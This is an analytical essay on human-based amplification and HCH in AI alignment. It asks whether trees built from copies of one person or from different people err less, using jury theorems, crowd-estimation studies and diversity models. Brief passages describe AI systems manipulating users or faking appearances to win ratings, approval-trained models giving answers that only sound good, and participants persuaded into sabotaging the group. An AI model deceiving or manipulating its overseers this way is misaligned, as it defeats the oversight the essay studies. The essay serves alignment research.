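# One person copied or many people combined: the choice of participants in human-based amplification

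## Human-based amplification and the people in it

Human-based amplification is a family of proposals in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. In these proposals, a group answers a question that is too hard for any one participant by splitting it into parts, working on the parts separately and combining the results. A participant may be a person, an idealised copy of a person, or an AI system that imitates one. Developers would use the group's answers to train an AI system or to check its work. In the best-known version, which the researcher Paul Christiano set out between 2016 and 2018, every participant is a copy of the same person.

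### The problem: answers that one person cannot judge

Training an AI system requires a training signal, a way to tell the system how well it did. In the game of Go, a program can compute the score, and for labelling photographs, a person can supply the right answers. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks "beyond human scale", where neither method works, such as setting economic policy or securing a large computer network. No single person can do such a task, or take in enough of it to judge someone else's attempt. The eventual outcome could serve as the signal, but it can take far too long to arrive. A new transit system, for example, can be judged only after a decade or so.

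Developers often fall back on a proxy that is easy to measure. User-reported satisfaction, for example, tracks long-run benefit to society fairly well until a system optimises hard for it. Then the system may learn to keep up false appearances or to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's safety plan, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) imagine a more everyday case, in which an AI system drafts a contract several thousand pages long. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to check all of it. But if a second AI system points to a flaw in a few lines, a lawyer can read those lines and quickly decide whether the flaw is real. Amplification rests on the same hope that people who cannot judge the whole can still judge small pieces of it well.

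### Amplification and distillation

In the amplification step a person, H, answers a question with the help of several copies of the AI system in training, X. Christiano and colleagues write Amplifyᴴ(X) for this team. One of their examples is a comparison of two designs for a city's transit system. H cannot see at a glance which is better, so H breaks the question up, roughly like this:

- Which design is more useful?
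  - Which routes or groups of riders does each one serve badly?
  - How often will each be out of service?
- Which design costs less in total?
  - What did comparable projects cost to build?
  - How much disruption will construction cause?
- What could go wrong with each?

Copies of X answer the subquestions, and H reads the answers and decides. To decide, H has to weigh cost against usefulness and judge which risks are acceptable. The system is supposed to learn these value judgements too, so the choice of H matters even when every factual subanswer is correct.

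The team is slow and expensive to run. In the distillation step, developers therefore train X to produce directly the answer that the team would have given. The 2018 version runs four processes side by side:

1. H and X answer a sample of questions together. H poses a subquestion, X answers it, they repeat this a fixed number of times, and H gives a final answer. The developers store the whole exchange.
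2. A second model, H′, learns from these records to predict H's decisions, both the subquestions and the final answers.
3. H′ takes H's place and, together with X, answers many more questions.
4. X learns from the resulting pairs of questions and answers.

At the start X answers at random, so H is effectively alone, and X learns to copy the simple answers that H can give unaided. H can then use X's simple answers to manage slightly harder questions, and X learns those answers too. As this repeats, the team stays slightly better than X alone, and X keeps learning from it. If all goes well, X ends up approximating what an exponentially large team of copies of H would say. The teamwork need not be efficient, since X can still learn from ten agents who together do only 10% better than one.

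Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points. X learned them almost as fast as a system trained on the correct answers, at about twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, depending on the problem, while ordinary training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. But H in these experiments was a hand-written program. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), the announcement for general readers, explains that a real human would have introduced complications and that the company had put off using one. The results are decent evidence that the training loop is stable, but, as the researchers acknowledge, they don't show whether people can split up interesting real questions.

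### Humans Consulting HCH

Christiano (2018) had already described where the loop would lead if it ran forever and the imitation were perfect, in *Humans Consulting HCH*, a short post that he wrote in January 2016 and reposted in November 2018. He imagines a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. Hugh can thus consult a copy of himself, who can consult a further copy, and so on. HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", so the name contains itself, as the process does.

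Readers immediately asked how this could stop. If Hugh passes each question on unchanged, so does every copy, and nobody does any work. A commenter called Vaniver described a policy that does stop, in which Hugh answers whatever he can and splits the rest. If he can't prove a conjecture, he might see that three lemmas would be enough and send each one to a copy. The copy who receives the first lemma may need three smaller lemmas, and the copy who receives one of those may be able to prove it directly. The copies then pass their proofs back up. Christiano conceded that when questions lead round in a circle, HCH has no unique definition even for a fixed person, and some of the possible solutions may be bad.

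HCH is a family of systems. Rafael Harth, in another comment on Christiano's post, gives HCH two parameters, the person h and the time t that each copy gets to think. Changing either one gives a different system, with different abilities and possibly different values. Another reader asked about a finite tree with ten levels, in which each copy has one day and can hand down ten questions. Christiano guessed that such a tree could go from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, at least if copies could also pass along pointers to material instead of the material itself. He added that this is hard to know and that most people are less optimistic. The reader was also less optimistic, arguing that a day is too short even to become fluent in calculus. The tree in this example holds about 1.1 billion copies of one person, who together do some three million years of work, but no copy works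 for more than a day.

Nobody can build that. Three different kinds of participant appear in the literature under the same letter H, and it is easy to slide from one to another:

| Participant | What it is | Where it figures |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal copy | The same person, exactly, with a fresh stretch of time | Definitions and arguments about HCH |
| AI imitation | A model's prediction of what the person would say | Any large system that someone might really train |
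| Hired person | One of many people, each at work on a piece | Experiments |

Christiano's buildable variant of HCH, called HCHᴾ, uses AI imitations. HCHᴾ is what a prediction algorithm, P, guesses a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ. The imitation can be no more capable than P, and it can be wrong about the person. Hired people, by contrast, differ from one another whether or not the experimenter wants them to, so an experiment with them is never quite a test of HCH.

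### Training by imitation and training by approval

The limit is HCH only if X learns by imitation. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) distinguishes two ways to train the model, which it calls M.

In imitative amplification, M learns to reproduce what a human with access to M would say. With unlimited data, model size and training time, this converges on HCH, a tree made up entirely of people. Hubinger begins his case for its safety by arguing that if all the thinking comes from humans, and the developers can choose and instruct those humans, the developers have some control over the result. He adds that HCH's alignment probably depends heavily on the specific humans and on the policy they follow. Its ability probably does too, because amplification needs people who can always break a hard task into easier ones. Only the people who supply the training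 data need this skill, and they need it only after whatever preparation they receive.

In approval-based amplification, M learns to give answers that the human, again with M's help, will rate highly. The limit is then a different tree, in which people alternate with models that maximise people's approval. Such models might come up with ideas that no human would have had, since recognising a good idea is often easier than producing one. They might also produce answers that merely sound good. The limit is HCH only when the human's rating measures how close M's answer is to the one the human would have given before seeing it.

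The choice of person matters whether the model is trained by imitation or by approval. A model trained to imitate the person reproduces the gaps in their thinking. Training on the person's approval instead rewards the model for any bad answer they fail to catch because of those gaps.

### Amplification in current oversight research

Researchers today treat amplification as one branch of scalable oversight, the search for ways in which people, or weaker AI systems, can reliably supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Google DeepMind calls scalable oversight "amplified oversight". Shah and colleagues aim for feedback as good as a human could give if they understood all the system's reasons for an answer and had unlimited ability to reflect. Their main example is debate, in which two copies of an AI system critique each other's answers in front of a human judge. They cover iterated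 amplification in a few sentences, under "other recursive AI assistance", and leave open what form human involvement should take. They also warn that people may be systematically biased even on fairly simple questions, which would be a problem for any method that turns hard questions into simple ones.

Experiments on debate in the past few years have also had mixed results. Debate has sometimes helped human judges. When the judge was a weaker language model with access to the same information as the debaters, debate did not clearly beat asking the judge directly. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) compared two simple oversight protocols on people and found no overall advantage for either. In their main experiment, participants who did their own research online ended up more confident in the AI system's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues caution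 that this is weak evidence about scalable oversight in general. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) likewise judges it premature to rank debate against related methods for AI agents in commercial use.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent work to amplification with hired people. It collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on tasks such as spotting deception or unsafe plans. Committees of three unaided raters were right on 62.5% of the items and the AI system on 65.3%. Because they failed on partly different items, choosing the right answer whenever either had it would have reached 78.0%. In one form of assistance, an AI model divided each task into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. With this assistance, committee accuracy rose to 64.5% overall but fell from 36.2% to 21.8%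 on the items that the model got wrong when working alone. The comparison is observational, so the assistance may not fully explain these changes.

This arrangement is close to the reverse of Christiano's, in which the person divides the question and the AI answers the parts. It therefore tells us little about how well people can divide questions. I would take it more as a warning about

 how easily a scheme with people in it can turn into people approving one model's answers: on one of the eight datasets, 86.5% of sessions left the rater no unanswered subtask at all.

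### One person or many

The original texts use copies of a single person partly because this keeps the definition simple. Apart from circular questions, the person and the time per copy are enough to define HCH, whereas a mixed group needs further rules about who belongs to it, who gets which question and who settles disagreements. A single person also fits what Christiano wanted to define. He offered HCH as the best precise account he knew of "a human's enlightened judgment", meaning roughly what Hugh would conclude if he could think for far longer than a life allows. If other people were in the tree, the conclusion would no longer be Hugh's. Christiano and colleagues also mention a practical advantage, which is that copies of one system, all trained only to solve the problem in front of them, bring no office politics or conflicting preferences.

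These are good reasons in theoretical work, but weaker ones for someone building a system. Christiano's hopes for HCH were conditional on the human being "suitably prudent and wise". In practice, H would more likely be a group of researchers with software, a library and outside advisers, so it may be better to read H as "human process" than as "human". A group brings a wider range of knowledge to each point in the tree, but the same group is still copied to every point, and every copy misses whatever all its members miss.

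A monoculture here is a group whose participants are all copies of one person, or are otherwise so alike that they fail on the same questions. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole field planted with a single crop. Suppose Hugh never thinks of passengers who cannot climb stairs when he compares the two transit designs. The copy who lists badly served riders will leave them out, and the copy who checks the list will miss the omission. Adding copies only makes the answers more thorough for questions that Hugh would think to ask.

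Hardly anyone has directly tested whether the group would do better if its participants were different people, or what drawbacks the change would have, so most of the evidence comes from ordinary human groups and from groups of AI agents. Copies can already catch chance errors by asking again, since a participant would probably not repeat them. But asking again doesn't catch shared errors, which all the copies make because they think alike. Different people might catch some of those if they can read and correct one another's work. However, reading one another's work also exposes them to harmful messages, texts that make whoever reads them stop working honestly for the group.

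## Why copies of one person make the same mistakes

Hugh's failure to think of passengers who cannot climb stairs is a shared error, whereas reading a construction cost from the wrong row of a table would be a chance error. Many mistakes fall between the two, because a person may overlook something nine days out of ten and think of it on the tenth. Whether more copies help with a question therefore depends on how often the person gets it wrong.

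### Removing chance errors

Chance errors are a serious problem in a large tree even though each one is rare. In *Odds Law*, Aksu (2026) works out how errors build up when every step must be right for the answer to be right. If the steps fail independently, their success rates multiply. With steps that are 99% reliable, a chain of ten succeeds about 90% of the time, a chain of a hundred about 37% of the time, and a chain of a thousand almost never.

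Christiano's remedy is reliability amplification, which combines several participants who usually behave well into a group that behaves well more reliably. In his simplest version, three participants discuss a decision and each proposes an action. Each then votes for every proposal they approve of, and the group picks at random among the proposals with the most votes. If each participant has a 1% chance of failing badly, at least one of the three will fail about 3% of the time, but two or more will fail only about 0.03% of the time. If two participants can always outvote a third who fails, the group fails about thirty times less often than one participant.

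Engineers have long protected computers by running a calculation three times and keeping the most common result. This works because the calculation has one right result, whereas an open question can have many good answers. Christiano imagines a participant who picks at random among 99 good answers and one bad one. Voting won't bring the failure rate below 1% unless participants who hold different good answers can agree on one of them. The participants must also be about equally able, since a much cleverer saboteur in a group of three could steer the other two. And in a task with many steps, they need a plan that all of them understand, or the group will be stuck when the one who thought of it fails.

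Paul Christiano uses copies of himself to show where the method stops working. On one day in a million, he might feel an irresistible urge to do harm. A group of copies could make this much rarer, because the urge is very unlikely to affect several of them at once. But if a clever argument would persuade Christiano to sabotage the group, ten copies who read it will all turn against the group, leaving nobody to outvote them. The 0.03% came from multiplying 1% by 1%, which is valid only when one participant's failure makes another's no more likely. Here the same argument makes all ten fail. Christiano treats resistance to such texts as a separate problem, security amplification, but copies can also share honest mistakes, since a misleading statistic that fools him will fool all ten.

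### What an extra copy is worth

The gain from adding copies is easiest to calculate when they estimate a number, such as the yearly running cost of a tram line, and the group takes the average. Let n be the number of copies, s² the variance of each copy's error (its average squared distance from the mean error), and r the error correlation between any two copies. The variance of the average adds up n terms for the copies' own errors and n(n−1) terms for the pairs, and divides by n²:

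variance of the average = [n·s² + n(n−1)·r·s²] / n² = s²[(1−r)/n + r]

As n grows, (1−r)/n shrinks towards zero, but r does not change. So if r = 0.5, even an unlimited number of copies can only halve the variance.

The effective number of participants is the number of independent people whose average would have the same variance. Independent people would give s²/m for a group of m, and setting the two expressions equal gives

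m = n / (1 + (n−1)r)

which approaches 1/r as n grows.

| Copies | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.22 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 1.25 |
| No limit | No limit | 10 | 2 | 1.25 |

At r = 0.5, a thousand copies are worth about two independent people, and the first ten copies provide most of that gain. The same formula appears in tests of AI systems, where *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine AI judges is worth about two independent judges.

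For the ideal copies in HCH, r is 1, and a thousand identical requests return the same answer, including any mistakes. Asking again can remove chance errors only if something varies between the copies. An AI imitation can supply this variation by drawing its answer at random from the answers Hugh might give. Developers could also copy Hugh on different days or word the question differently for each copy.

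### Why a vote can get stuck at 90 out of 100

Many questions have a right answer, but people's answers to them cannot be averaged, so a group has to vote. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if votes are independent and every voter has the same probability, above one half, of being right, the majority is more likely to be right as the group grows, and that likelihood approaches certainty. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021), in *Jury Theorems*, describe the optimistic message of several such theorems as being that crowds are wise. Another survey, also called *Jury Theorems*, describes the independence assumption as highly problematic even when voters never communicate. Voters who face the same question may face the same misleading evidence, and copies of one person also bring the same memories and habits to it.

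Suppose a person answers 100 yes-or-no questions. She always gets 10 of them wrong, and she gets each of the other 90 wrong one time in five. On average, one copy of her gets 0.8 × 90 = 72 right. A majority of three copies gets about 81 right, a majority of five about 85 and a majority of eleven about 89. A majority of very many copies gets 90 right but never more, because every copy votes for the wrong answer on the other 10.

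This can happen even if the person is not wrong every time. Aksu shows that shared causes of error keep the majority's error rate above some minimum exactly when they can push the voters' chance of being right below one half. When that chance is below one half, voting makes errors more likely. On a question that the person gets right 40% of the time, a majority of 11 copies is right about 25% of the time, and a majority of 101 copies about 2%. If she had a 40% chance on each of her 10 hard questions, a single copy would get 76 of the 100 right, including four of the hard ones. A vote among very many copies would still get 90, gaining 18 answers on the easier questions and losing all four on the hard ones.

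The error correlation alone does not determine the accuracy at which a majority vote levels off as copies are added. In the original example the correlation is 0.29, so a very large number of copies has an effective number of about 3.5. Now take another person, who always gets 42 questions right and gets each of the other 58 right with a probability of 30 in 58, or just over half. She also averages 72, and her copies have almost the same error correlation, 0.28. But she is more likely to be right than wrong on every question, so a majority vote of several thousand copies of her would get nearly all 100 right. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of AI trading signals, makes the more general point that correlations between pairs of voters do not fix the accuracy of a majority of three, which also depends on how often all three are right together.

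So the effective number is exact for the variance of an average but only a rough guide to a vote. Developers would most like to know the share of questions that their chosen person gets wrong more than half the time, but they cannot infer it from the copies' agreement. The first person's copies are unanimous on the 10 questions that she always fails, just as they would be on questions that she always gets right.

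### Asking the same person twice

Nobody can copy a person, so the closest available experiment is to ask one person the same question twice. Vul and Pashler did this in 2008 with eight general-knowledge questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. After finishing the list, participants learned that they had to make a second, different guess for each question. One group of 255 people guessed again immediately, and another group of 173 did so three weeks later.

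In the group that guessed again immediately, the mean squared error was 555 for the first guess, 638 for the second and 508 for the average of the two. In the group that guessed again after three weeks, the figures were 542, 610 and 447. Averaging reduced the error of the first guess by about 8% in the immediate group and about 18% in the delayed group. The second guesses were worse than the first, so participants had probably not looked up the answers in the meantime.

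Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, repeated the experiment with a preregistered analysis plan. The average again beat either single guess, whether the second guess came immediately or three weeks later. The extra benefit of waiting is less certain. Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, report that it did not appear in this replication, although they found it themselves in a far larger set of guesses.

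Van Dolder and van den Assem used data from a Dutch casino chain. In the last seven weeks of 2013, 2014 and 2015, visitors could guess the number of objects in a transparent container shaped like a champagne glass. Those who came closest shared €100,000 each year. The three competitions drew about 1.2 million guesses, and about 60,000 people guessed more than once each year. The researchers measured errors on a logarithmic scale because some guesses were far too high. They then asked how many different people's guesses they would have to average to match the accuracy of averaging many guesses by one person.

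Averaging ten guesses by one person was as accurate as averaging 1.6 to 2.0 guesses by different people, depending on the year and the sample. Extrapolating to infinitely many guesses raised this only to 1.6 to 2.1. Part of this small gain came from learning, since people's later guesses tended to be better. When van Dolder and van den Assem removed the effect of learning by shuffling the order of the guesses, the limit fell to about 1.5.

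To explain the low limit, they divide the error of each guess into three parts:

error = μ + u + v

Here μ is a bias shared by the whole population, u is one person's own lasting bias, and v is noise that changes from guess to guess. Averaging one person's guesses removes only v, while averaging different people's guesses also removes u. If u has variance τ² and v has variance σ², the average of infinitely many guesses by one person is as accurate as the average of 1 + σ²/τ² guesses by different people. In the casino data τ² was about twice σ², which gives 1.5. The correlation formula, 1/r, gives the same number, because once the common bias μ is set aside, the error correlation r between two guesses by one person is τ²/(τ² + σ²), or about two thirds.

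A player's first two guesses were less alike when more time separated them. Their correlation was above 0.8 when the player entered them together and about 0.5 when they were several weeks apart. Players chose when to guess again, so the delay may not be the only cause of the difference. Van Dolder and van den Assem estimate that even with unlimited delays, one person's guesses would be worth no more than two people's.

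How far this carries over to copies is partly guesswork. A copy who sees a question for the first time has no earlier answer to remember, so it resembles a person who guesses again after a long delay. But if all the copies come from the same moment in Hugh's life, they share whatever was on his mind, and in that respect their answers resemble guesses one person makes in a single sitting. If Hugh were recorded over several months, a group of copies would probably come closer to being worth two people.

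The casino task may also make the copies look better than they would on other questions. Everyone looked at the same container, so people could differ only in how they saw it and reasoned about its shape. Van Dolder and van den Assem expect individual biases to matter more on most real questions, where people also differ in what they know. Missing a consideration is worse still, because errors in a number can fall on both sides of the truth and partly cancel, but nothing cancels the omission of a group of passengers. Combining different people also has limits, because it does not reduce μ. In 2015 the geometric mean of all the casino guesses, the appropriate average for such data, was 86% too high.

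### Giving the copies different work

Copies of one person may still make different mistakes, because each copy in an amplification tree has different notes and instructions. One copy lists the badly served riders, another looks up costs, and a third searches the first two answers for flaws.

Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, tested a simple form of this idea. They asked 101 students in Basel to date 40 historical events, such as the discovery of electricity, and then to guess again. Half received no special instructions for the second guess. The other half were told to assume that their first guess was wrong, think of reasons why, and base the second guess on those reasons. Averaging the two guesses improved accuracy by 0.3 percentage points in the group without instructions and by 4.1 points in the group that argued against itself. Averaging a student's first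 guess with another student's improved it by 7.1 points.

Herzog and Hertwig attributed the differences to how often two guesses fall on opposite sides of the true date, so that their errors partly cancel. This happened in 7.9% of cases when students guessed again, in 13.6% when they argued against their first guess, and in 17.6% when the second guess came from someone else. They concluded that a person's own contrary opinion is worth about half as much as another person's.

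That conclusion depends on how improvement is measured. White and Antonakis, in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, found that students without special instructions had repeated their first guess exactly in a fifth of cases. Each repetition counts as a gain of zero, so the measure Herzog and Hertwig had used, each student's median gain, was often zero too. White and Antonakis instead compared each student's median error before and after averaging. By that measure both groups improved by the same amount, 5.1 years. Herzog and Hertwig (2013), in *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, accept that the advantage depends on the measure, but reply that people's reluctance to change their minds is a real psychological fact and there is no reason to exclude it when measuring accuracy. That is reasonable, but it leaves little evidence that telling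 people to think differently makes their errors much more varied. The 7.1 points for a second student also depend on the disputed measure.

Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, tried something similar with copies of an AI model, gpt-oss-120b, on 50 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Eight copies attempted each problem and then voted. When all eight had the same instructions, they solved an average of 39.3 problems per run over 21 runs. Nitarach then told some copies to start from small cases, to work backwards from the constraints, or to classify the problem before solving it. Two groups in which the original instructions were still the most common each solved 40 problems, and a group split evenly among all four sets of instructions solved 38.

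Nitarach concludes that more variety makes performance worse. But the 21 runs with identical instructions ranged from 34 to 42, so the differences could easily be luck, and it is safer to conclude only that the new roles brought no visible benefit. The evidence also doesn't support Nitarach's explanation that the copies' errors were already uncorrelated. The formula used to estimate the correlation on a single problem always gives −1/(N−1) for N attempts, whichever attempts succeed, so the estimates would be negative whether or not the errors were correlated. The estimates also leave out the problems that every copy failed, where shared errors would be most visible.

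A more promising role for a copy is that of checker. Nitarach reports that twenty attempts by the same model contained at least one right answer on about 45.5 of the 50 problems, while the best vote reached 42. On some problems, then, a right answer was probably there and lost the vote, and a good checker could have rescued it. Aksu gives the rule for how much a checker adds:

odds after the check = odds before the check × β/α

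where β is the share of right answers that the checker accepts and α the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts. Suppose a person solves a certain kind of problem one time in ten, so that the odds are 1 to 9. A checker who accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones multiplies the odds by nine, and half of the accepted answers are then right. A second, independent check of the same quality raises this to 90%. Majority voting on the same problems would almost always fail.

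The rule assumes, however, that the checker's mistakes are independent of the writer's. When one copy of Hugh checks another copy's answer, he may miss the same flaw that the other copy missed while writing. If he accepts 90% of his own wrong answers as well as 90% of his right ones, β/α is 1 and the check adds nothing. This problem is less serious for a formal proof, which a computer program can check without repeating Hugh's mistakes, than for a transit plan, where most of the checking depends on Hugh's judgement.

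Giving copies different work removes some shared errors. A copy with a manual on station access will list the passengers who cannot climb stairs, even if he would never have thought of them himself. A fresh copy is not attached to the answer another copy has already given, and a copy with one small piece to work on is less likely to lose track of it. But somebody has to decide that the manual is relevant. Hugh can make that decision only if he already knows that access matters, and if an outsider makes it, the correction comes from the outsider's knowledge.

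The copies share other errors in every role, including false beliefs that Hugh never thinks to look up, his standards for good evidence, and his habits in splitting questions. Suppose he always divides a comparison of two designs into usefulness, cost and risk, and never asks whether a third design beats both. No copy will ever receive that question. Better notes and cleverer roles further down the tree cannot fix this, because they only affect how well the copies answer the questions Hugh does ask.

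A bad habit can also affect answers that many branches of the tree need. In the comments on Christiano's post about HCH, Vaniver expected that copies might prove the same lemma thousands of times in different branches, because it is useful in many places. If Hugh tends to accept a certain invalid step, his false proof of that lemma could appear in all of those branches, and they would confirm one another. Vaniver suggested that copies could report back when they don't know how to make progress. This helps when a split leaves a copy stuck, but not when a bad split produces a plausible answer, because no copy would have a reason to report it.

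Copies do have the advantage that a shared habit needs correcting only once. If someone points out the missing question to Hugh before the developers copy him, every copy will ask it, but only someone who would have asked the question can point it out.

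## When different people correct one another

Suppose the developers stop copying Hugh and fill the tree with different people. One of them uses a wheelchair and immediately asks how passengers reach the platforms. The group clearly gains from having different members on that question, but on others the gain depends on how much the members' errors differ and how the group combines their answers. When the group averages numerical estimates, the gain can be calculated with an exact formula.

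### The error of an average

Let θ be the true value, x₁, x₂, … xₙ the guesses of n people, and c the average guess. Each person's error has two parts, the distance from that person's guess to the average and the distance from the average to the truth:

xᵢ − θ = (xᵢ − c) + (c − θ)

Now square both sides and average over the group. Squaring produces a cross term, 2(xᵢ − c)(c − θ), but this averages to zero because deviations from an average always cancel out. That leaves

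average of (xᵢ − θ)² = average of (xᵢ − c)² + (c − θ)²

or, with the terms rearranged,

group's squared error = average individual squared error − spread

where the spread is the average squared distance of the guesses from c. The social scientist Scott Page calls this identity the diversity prediction theorem.

Suppose the true value is 100 and four people guess 90, 95, 120 and 135. Their average is 110.

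| Guess | Squared error | Squared distance from 110 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 100 | 400 |
| 95 | 25 | 225 |
| 120 | 400 | 100 |
| 135 | 1,225 | 625 |
| Average | 437.5 | 337.5 |

The group's squared error is 437.5 − 337.5 = 100, which matches the direct calculation, (110 − 100)². Ideal copies of one person all give the same guess, so their spread is zero and their average has the same error as that person's guess. Four copies of the person who said 135 would have a squared error of 1,225, compared with 25 for four copies of the person who said 95.

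The mixed group's expected error of 100 is therefore much lower than the 437.5 for copies of a member picked at random, but higher than the 25 for copies of the best member. To copy the best member, developers must know who that is. If they pick the best person with probability q and otherwise pick one of the other three at random, the expected error is 25q + 575(1 − q), which is below 100 only when q is above about 86%. They also need the same person to be best on most questions, since in HCH one person answers all of them.

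More disagreement can make a group's average better or worse, so the identity does not show that disagreement is good in itself. If a fifth person joins and guesses 60, the spread rises from 337.5 to 670, the average becomes 100, and the group's error falls to zero. If the fifth person guesses 160 instead, the spread also rises to 670, but the average becomes 120 and the group's error quadruples to 400. Both guesses are far from the truth, but only the guess of 60 helps, because its error is in the opposite direction to the group's.

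*Collective Error = Average Individual Error*, a LessWrong forum discussion, includes the complaint that Page merely rearranged the bias-variance decomposition, a standard result in statistics. The complaint is fair, because the identity holds for any set of numbers and so isn't evidence that varied groups are accurate. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) points out that part of the result is more general. An average beats a randomly picked answer, in expectation, under any strictly convex measure of error, which roughly means that each further unit of error is penalized more than the last. Even this condition doesn't hold for some questions. If only the exact year of a law counts as correct, averaging a right answer with a wrong one produces a wrong answer.

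Page also gives a version for the expected error of the average:

expected squared error = B² + Var/n + [(n−1)/n] · Cov

B is the members' average bias, Var their average variance and Cov the average covariance between pairs. The last two terms are the correlation formula from the previous section, which put an upper limit on the effective number of participants. The first term matters most for the choice of people because, as with the casino guesses, combining copies of one person keeps all of that person's bias, while combining different people keeps only the bias they share.

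### Votes and dependence between voters

Condorcet's jury theorem assumes independent voters who are each more likely to be right than wrong. If every one of an odd number n of them is right with probability p, the chance that the majority is right is the sum of

C(n,k) · pᵏ · (1−p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

over every k from (n+1)/2 to n, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. If p is 0.6, a majority of three is right 65% of the time, a majority of eleven 75% and a majority of 101 about 98%.

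The person described earlier always fails on 10 questions out of 100 and fails on each of the others one time in five, so her copies could never get more than 90 right. If every voter is as able as she is but each has a different set of ten blind spots, scattered at random, a voter has a 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% chance of being right on any question, and the theorem's premises hold.

| Voters | Copies of one person | Different people |
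|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 72 |
| 3 | 81 | 81 |
| 5 | 85 | 86 |
| 11 | 89 | 94 |
| 101 | 90 | Nearly 100 |

With three voters, variety adds almost nothing, because chance errors are still the main problem. It helps more in larger groups, where voting removes the chance errors but not the blind spots that copies of one person share. Amplification uses very large groups, so variety should help most there.

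However, real blind spots are correlated, because even different voters share much of their evidence. *Jury Theorems* discusses a repair, which is to apply the theorem separately to each set of circumstances. Once the evidence is held fixed, the voters' remaining errors may well be independent. But some evidence is misleading, and voters who rely on it are each more likely to be wrong than right. The theorem's two premises, that voters err independently and that each is more likely to be right than wrong, are therefore almost never true together.

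A more realistic theorem in the same survey requires only that voters meet helpful circumstances more often than equally misleading ones. Larger groups are still more reliable, but their accuracy approaches a limit below 100%. The limit is the probability that the circumstances are helpful, plus half the probability that they are neutral. If the evidence misleads most people on 4 of the 100 questions, a vote among a million different people gets about 96 right.

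When votes are correlated, the majority can even be less accurate than a single voter. In *Dynamics of jury competence with correlated judgments*, Kaniovski and Zaigraev (2026) model equally able voters whose votes have the same correlation in every pair, and ignore any dependence beyond pairs. Under their formula, a majority vote of three is less accurate than a single voter whenever the correlation is above one third and the three are not perfect copies.

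A majority vote can be less accurate than each of the people voting. For example, three people answer 27 questions. All three are right on 16 and all three are wrong on five. On each of the remaining six, one person is right but is outvoted by the other two, who give the same wrong answer. This happens to each person twice, so everyone gets 18 answers right, but the majority gets only 16.

Unequal ability is less of a problem. Owen, Grofman and Feld proved that a very large group of independent voters is almost sure to be right if their average probability of being right is above one half, even if many of them are poor judges. If the average is below one half, the group is almost sure to be wrong. Small groups can be exceptions. If three of five voters are each right 80% of the time and the other two are always wrong, the average is 48%, but the majority is right 51.2% of the time because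 it needs only the three good voters to be right together.

The wheelchair user is like the lone voter in the 27 questions. If the group votes on a finished list of badly served riders and only she has thought about stairs, she loses, but if she can explain what is missing, the others will probably see at once that she is right. A mixed group may therefore gain much more from reading one another's reasons than from counting votes, although discussion also makes members less independent.

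### Getting stuck in different places

Much of the work in amplification is a search for something better, such as a shorter proof or a cheaper route, and one participant can take over where another gets stuck. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, model this as a search for the highest of 2,000 random values arranged on a circle.

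Each problem-solver in the model is a simple program with an ordered list of three different step lengths between 1 and 20, for example 12, 4 and 13. This one checks the value 12 positions ahead and moves there if it is higher. Then it tries 4, then 13, then 12 again, and it stops when none of the three leads to a higher value. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 such solvers. In a group they take turns, each starting where the last one stopped. Hong and Page found that ten solvers picked at random did better as a group than the ten that scored highest alone.

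Page's explanation, in the University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks* (2004), is that the best solvers tend to approach a problem in similar ways. The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), reran the simulation and printed one group of each kind, which makes it possible to check. Her ten best solvers use only 10 of the 20 step lengths between them, while her ten random solvers use 19. (A typical random ten would use about 16.)

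A group gets stuck only at a position from which none of its step lengths leads to a higher value. When values are random, about one position in 11 is like this for her ten best solvers, and about one in 20 for her ten random ones. For any number of copies of a single solver, the figure is one in four, because the copies have only three step lengths between them.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem, with these premises:

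- A solver never makes a solution worse, and running it a second time changes nothing.
- Every solver, working alone, sometimes gets stuck short of the best solution.
- Wherever the group stands short of the best solution, some solver moves on from there.
- One solver has a higher average score than all the others.

Under the theorem's conditions, a large enough group picked at random will beat an equally large group of the best solvers from a much larger pool.

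Thompson objects that the theorem does little more than restate its premises. She illustrates this with six kinds of solver, one for each face of a die, so that each throw picks a solver. Fifty throws will almost certainly include all six kinds, which by assumption always find the best solution together. But the best fifty solvers from 10,000 throws will all be copies of the best kind, which by assumption sometimes gets stuck. She also found a mistake. Solvers can move back and forth between two equally good solutions without improving, so the theorem needs the further premise that no two solutions have the same value.

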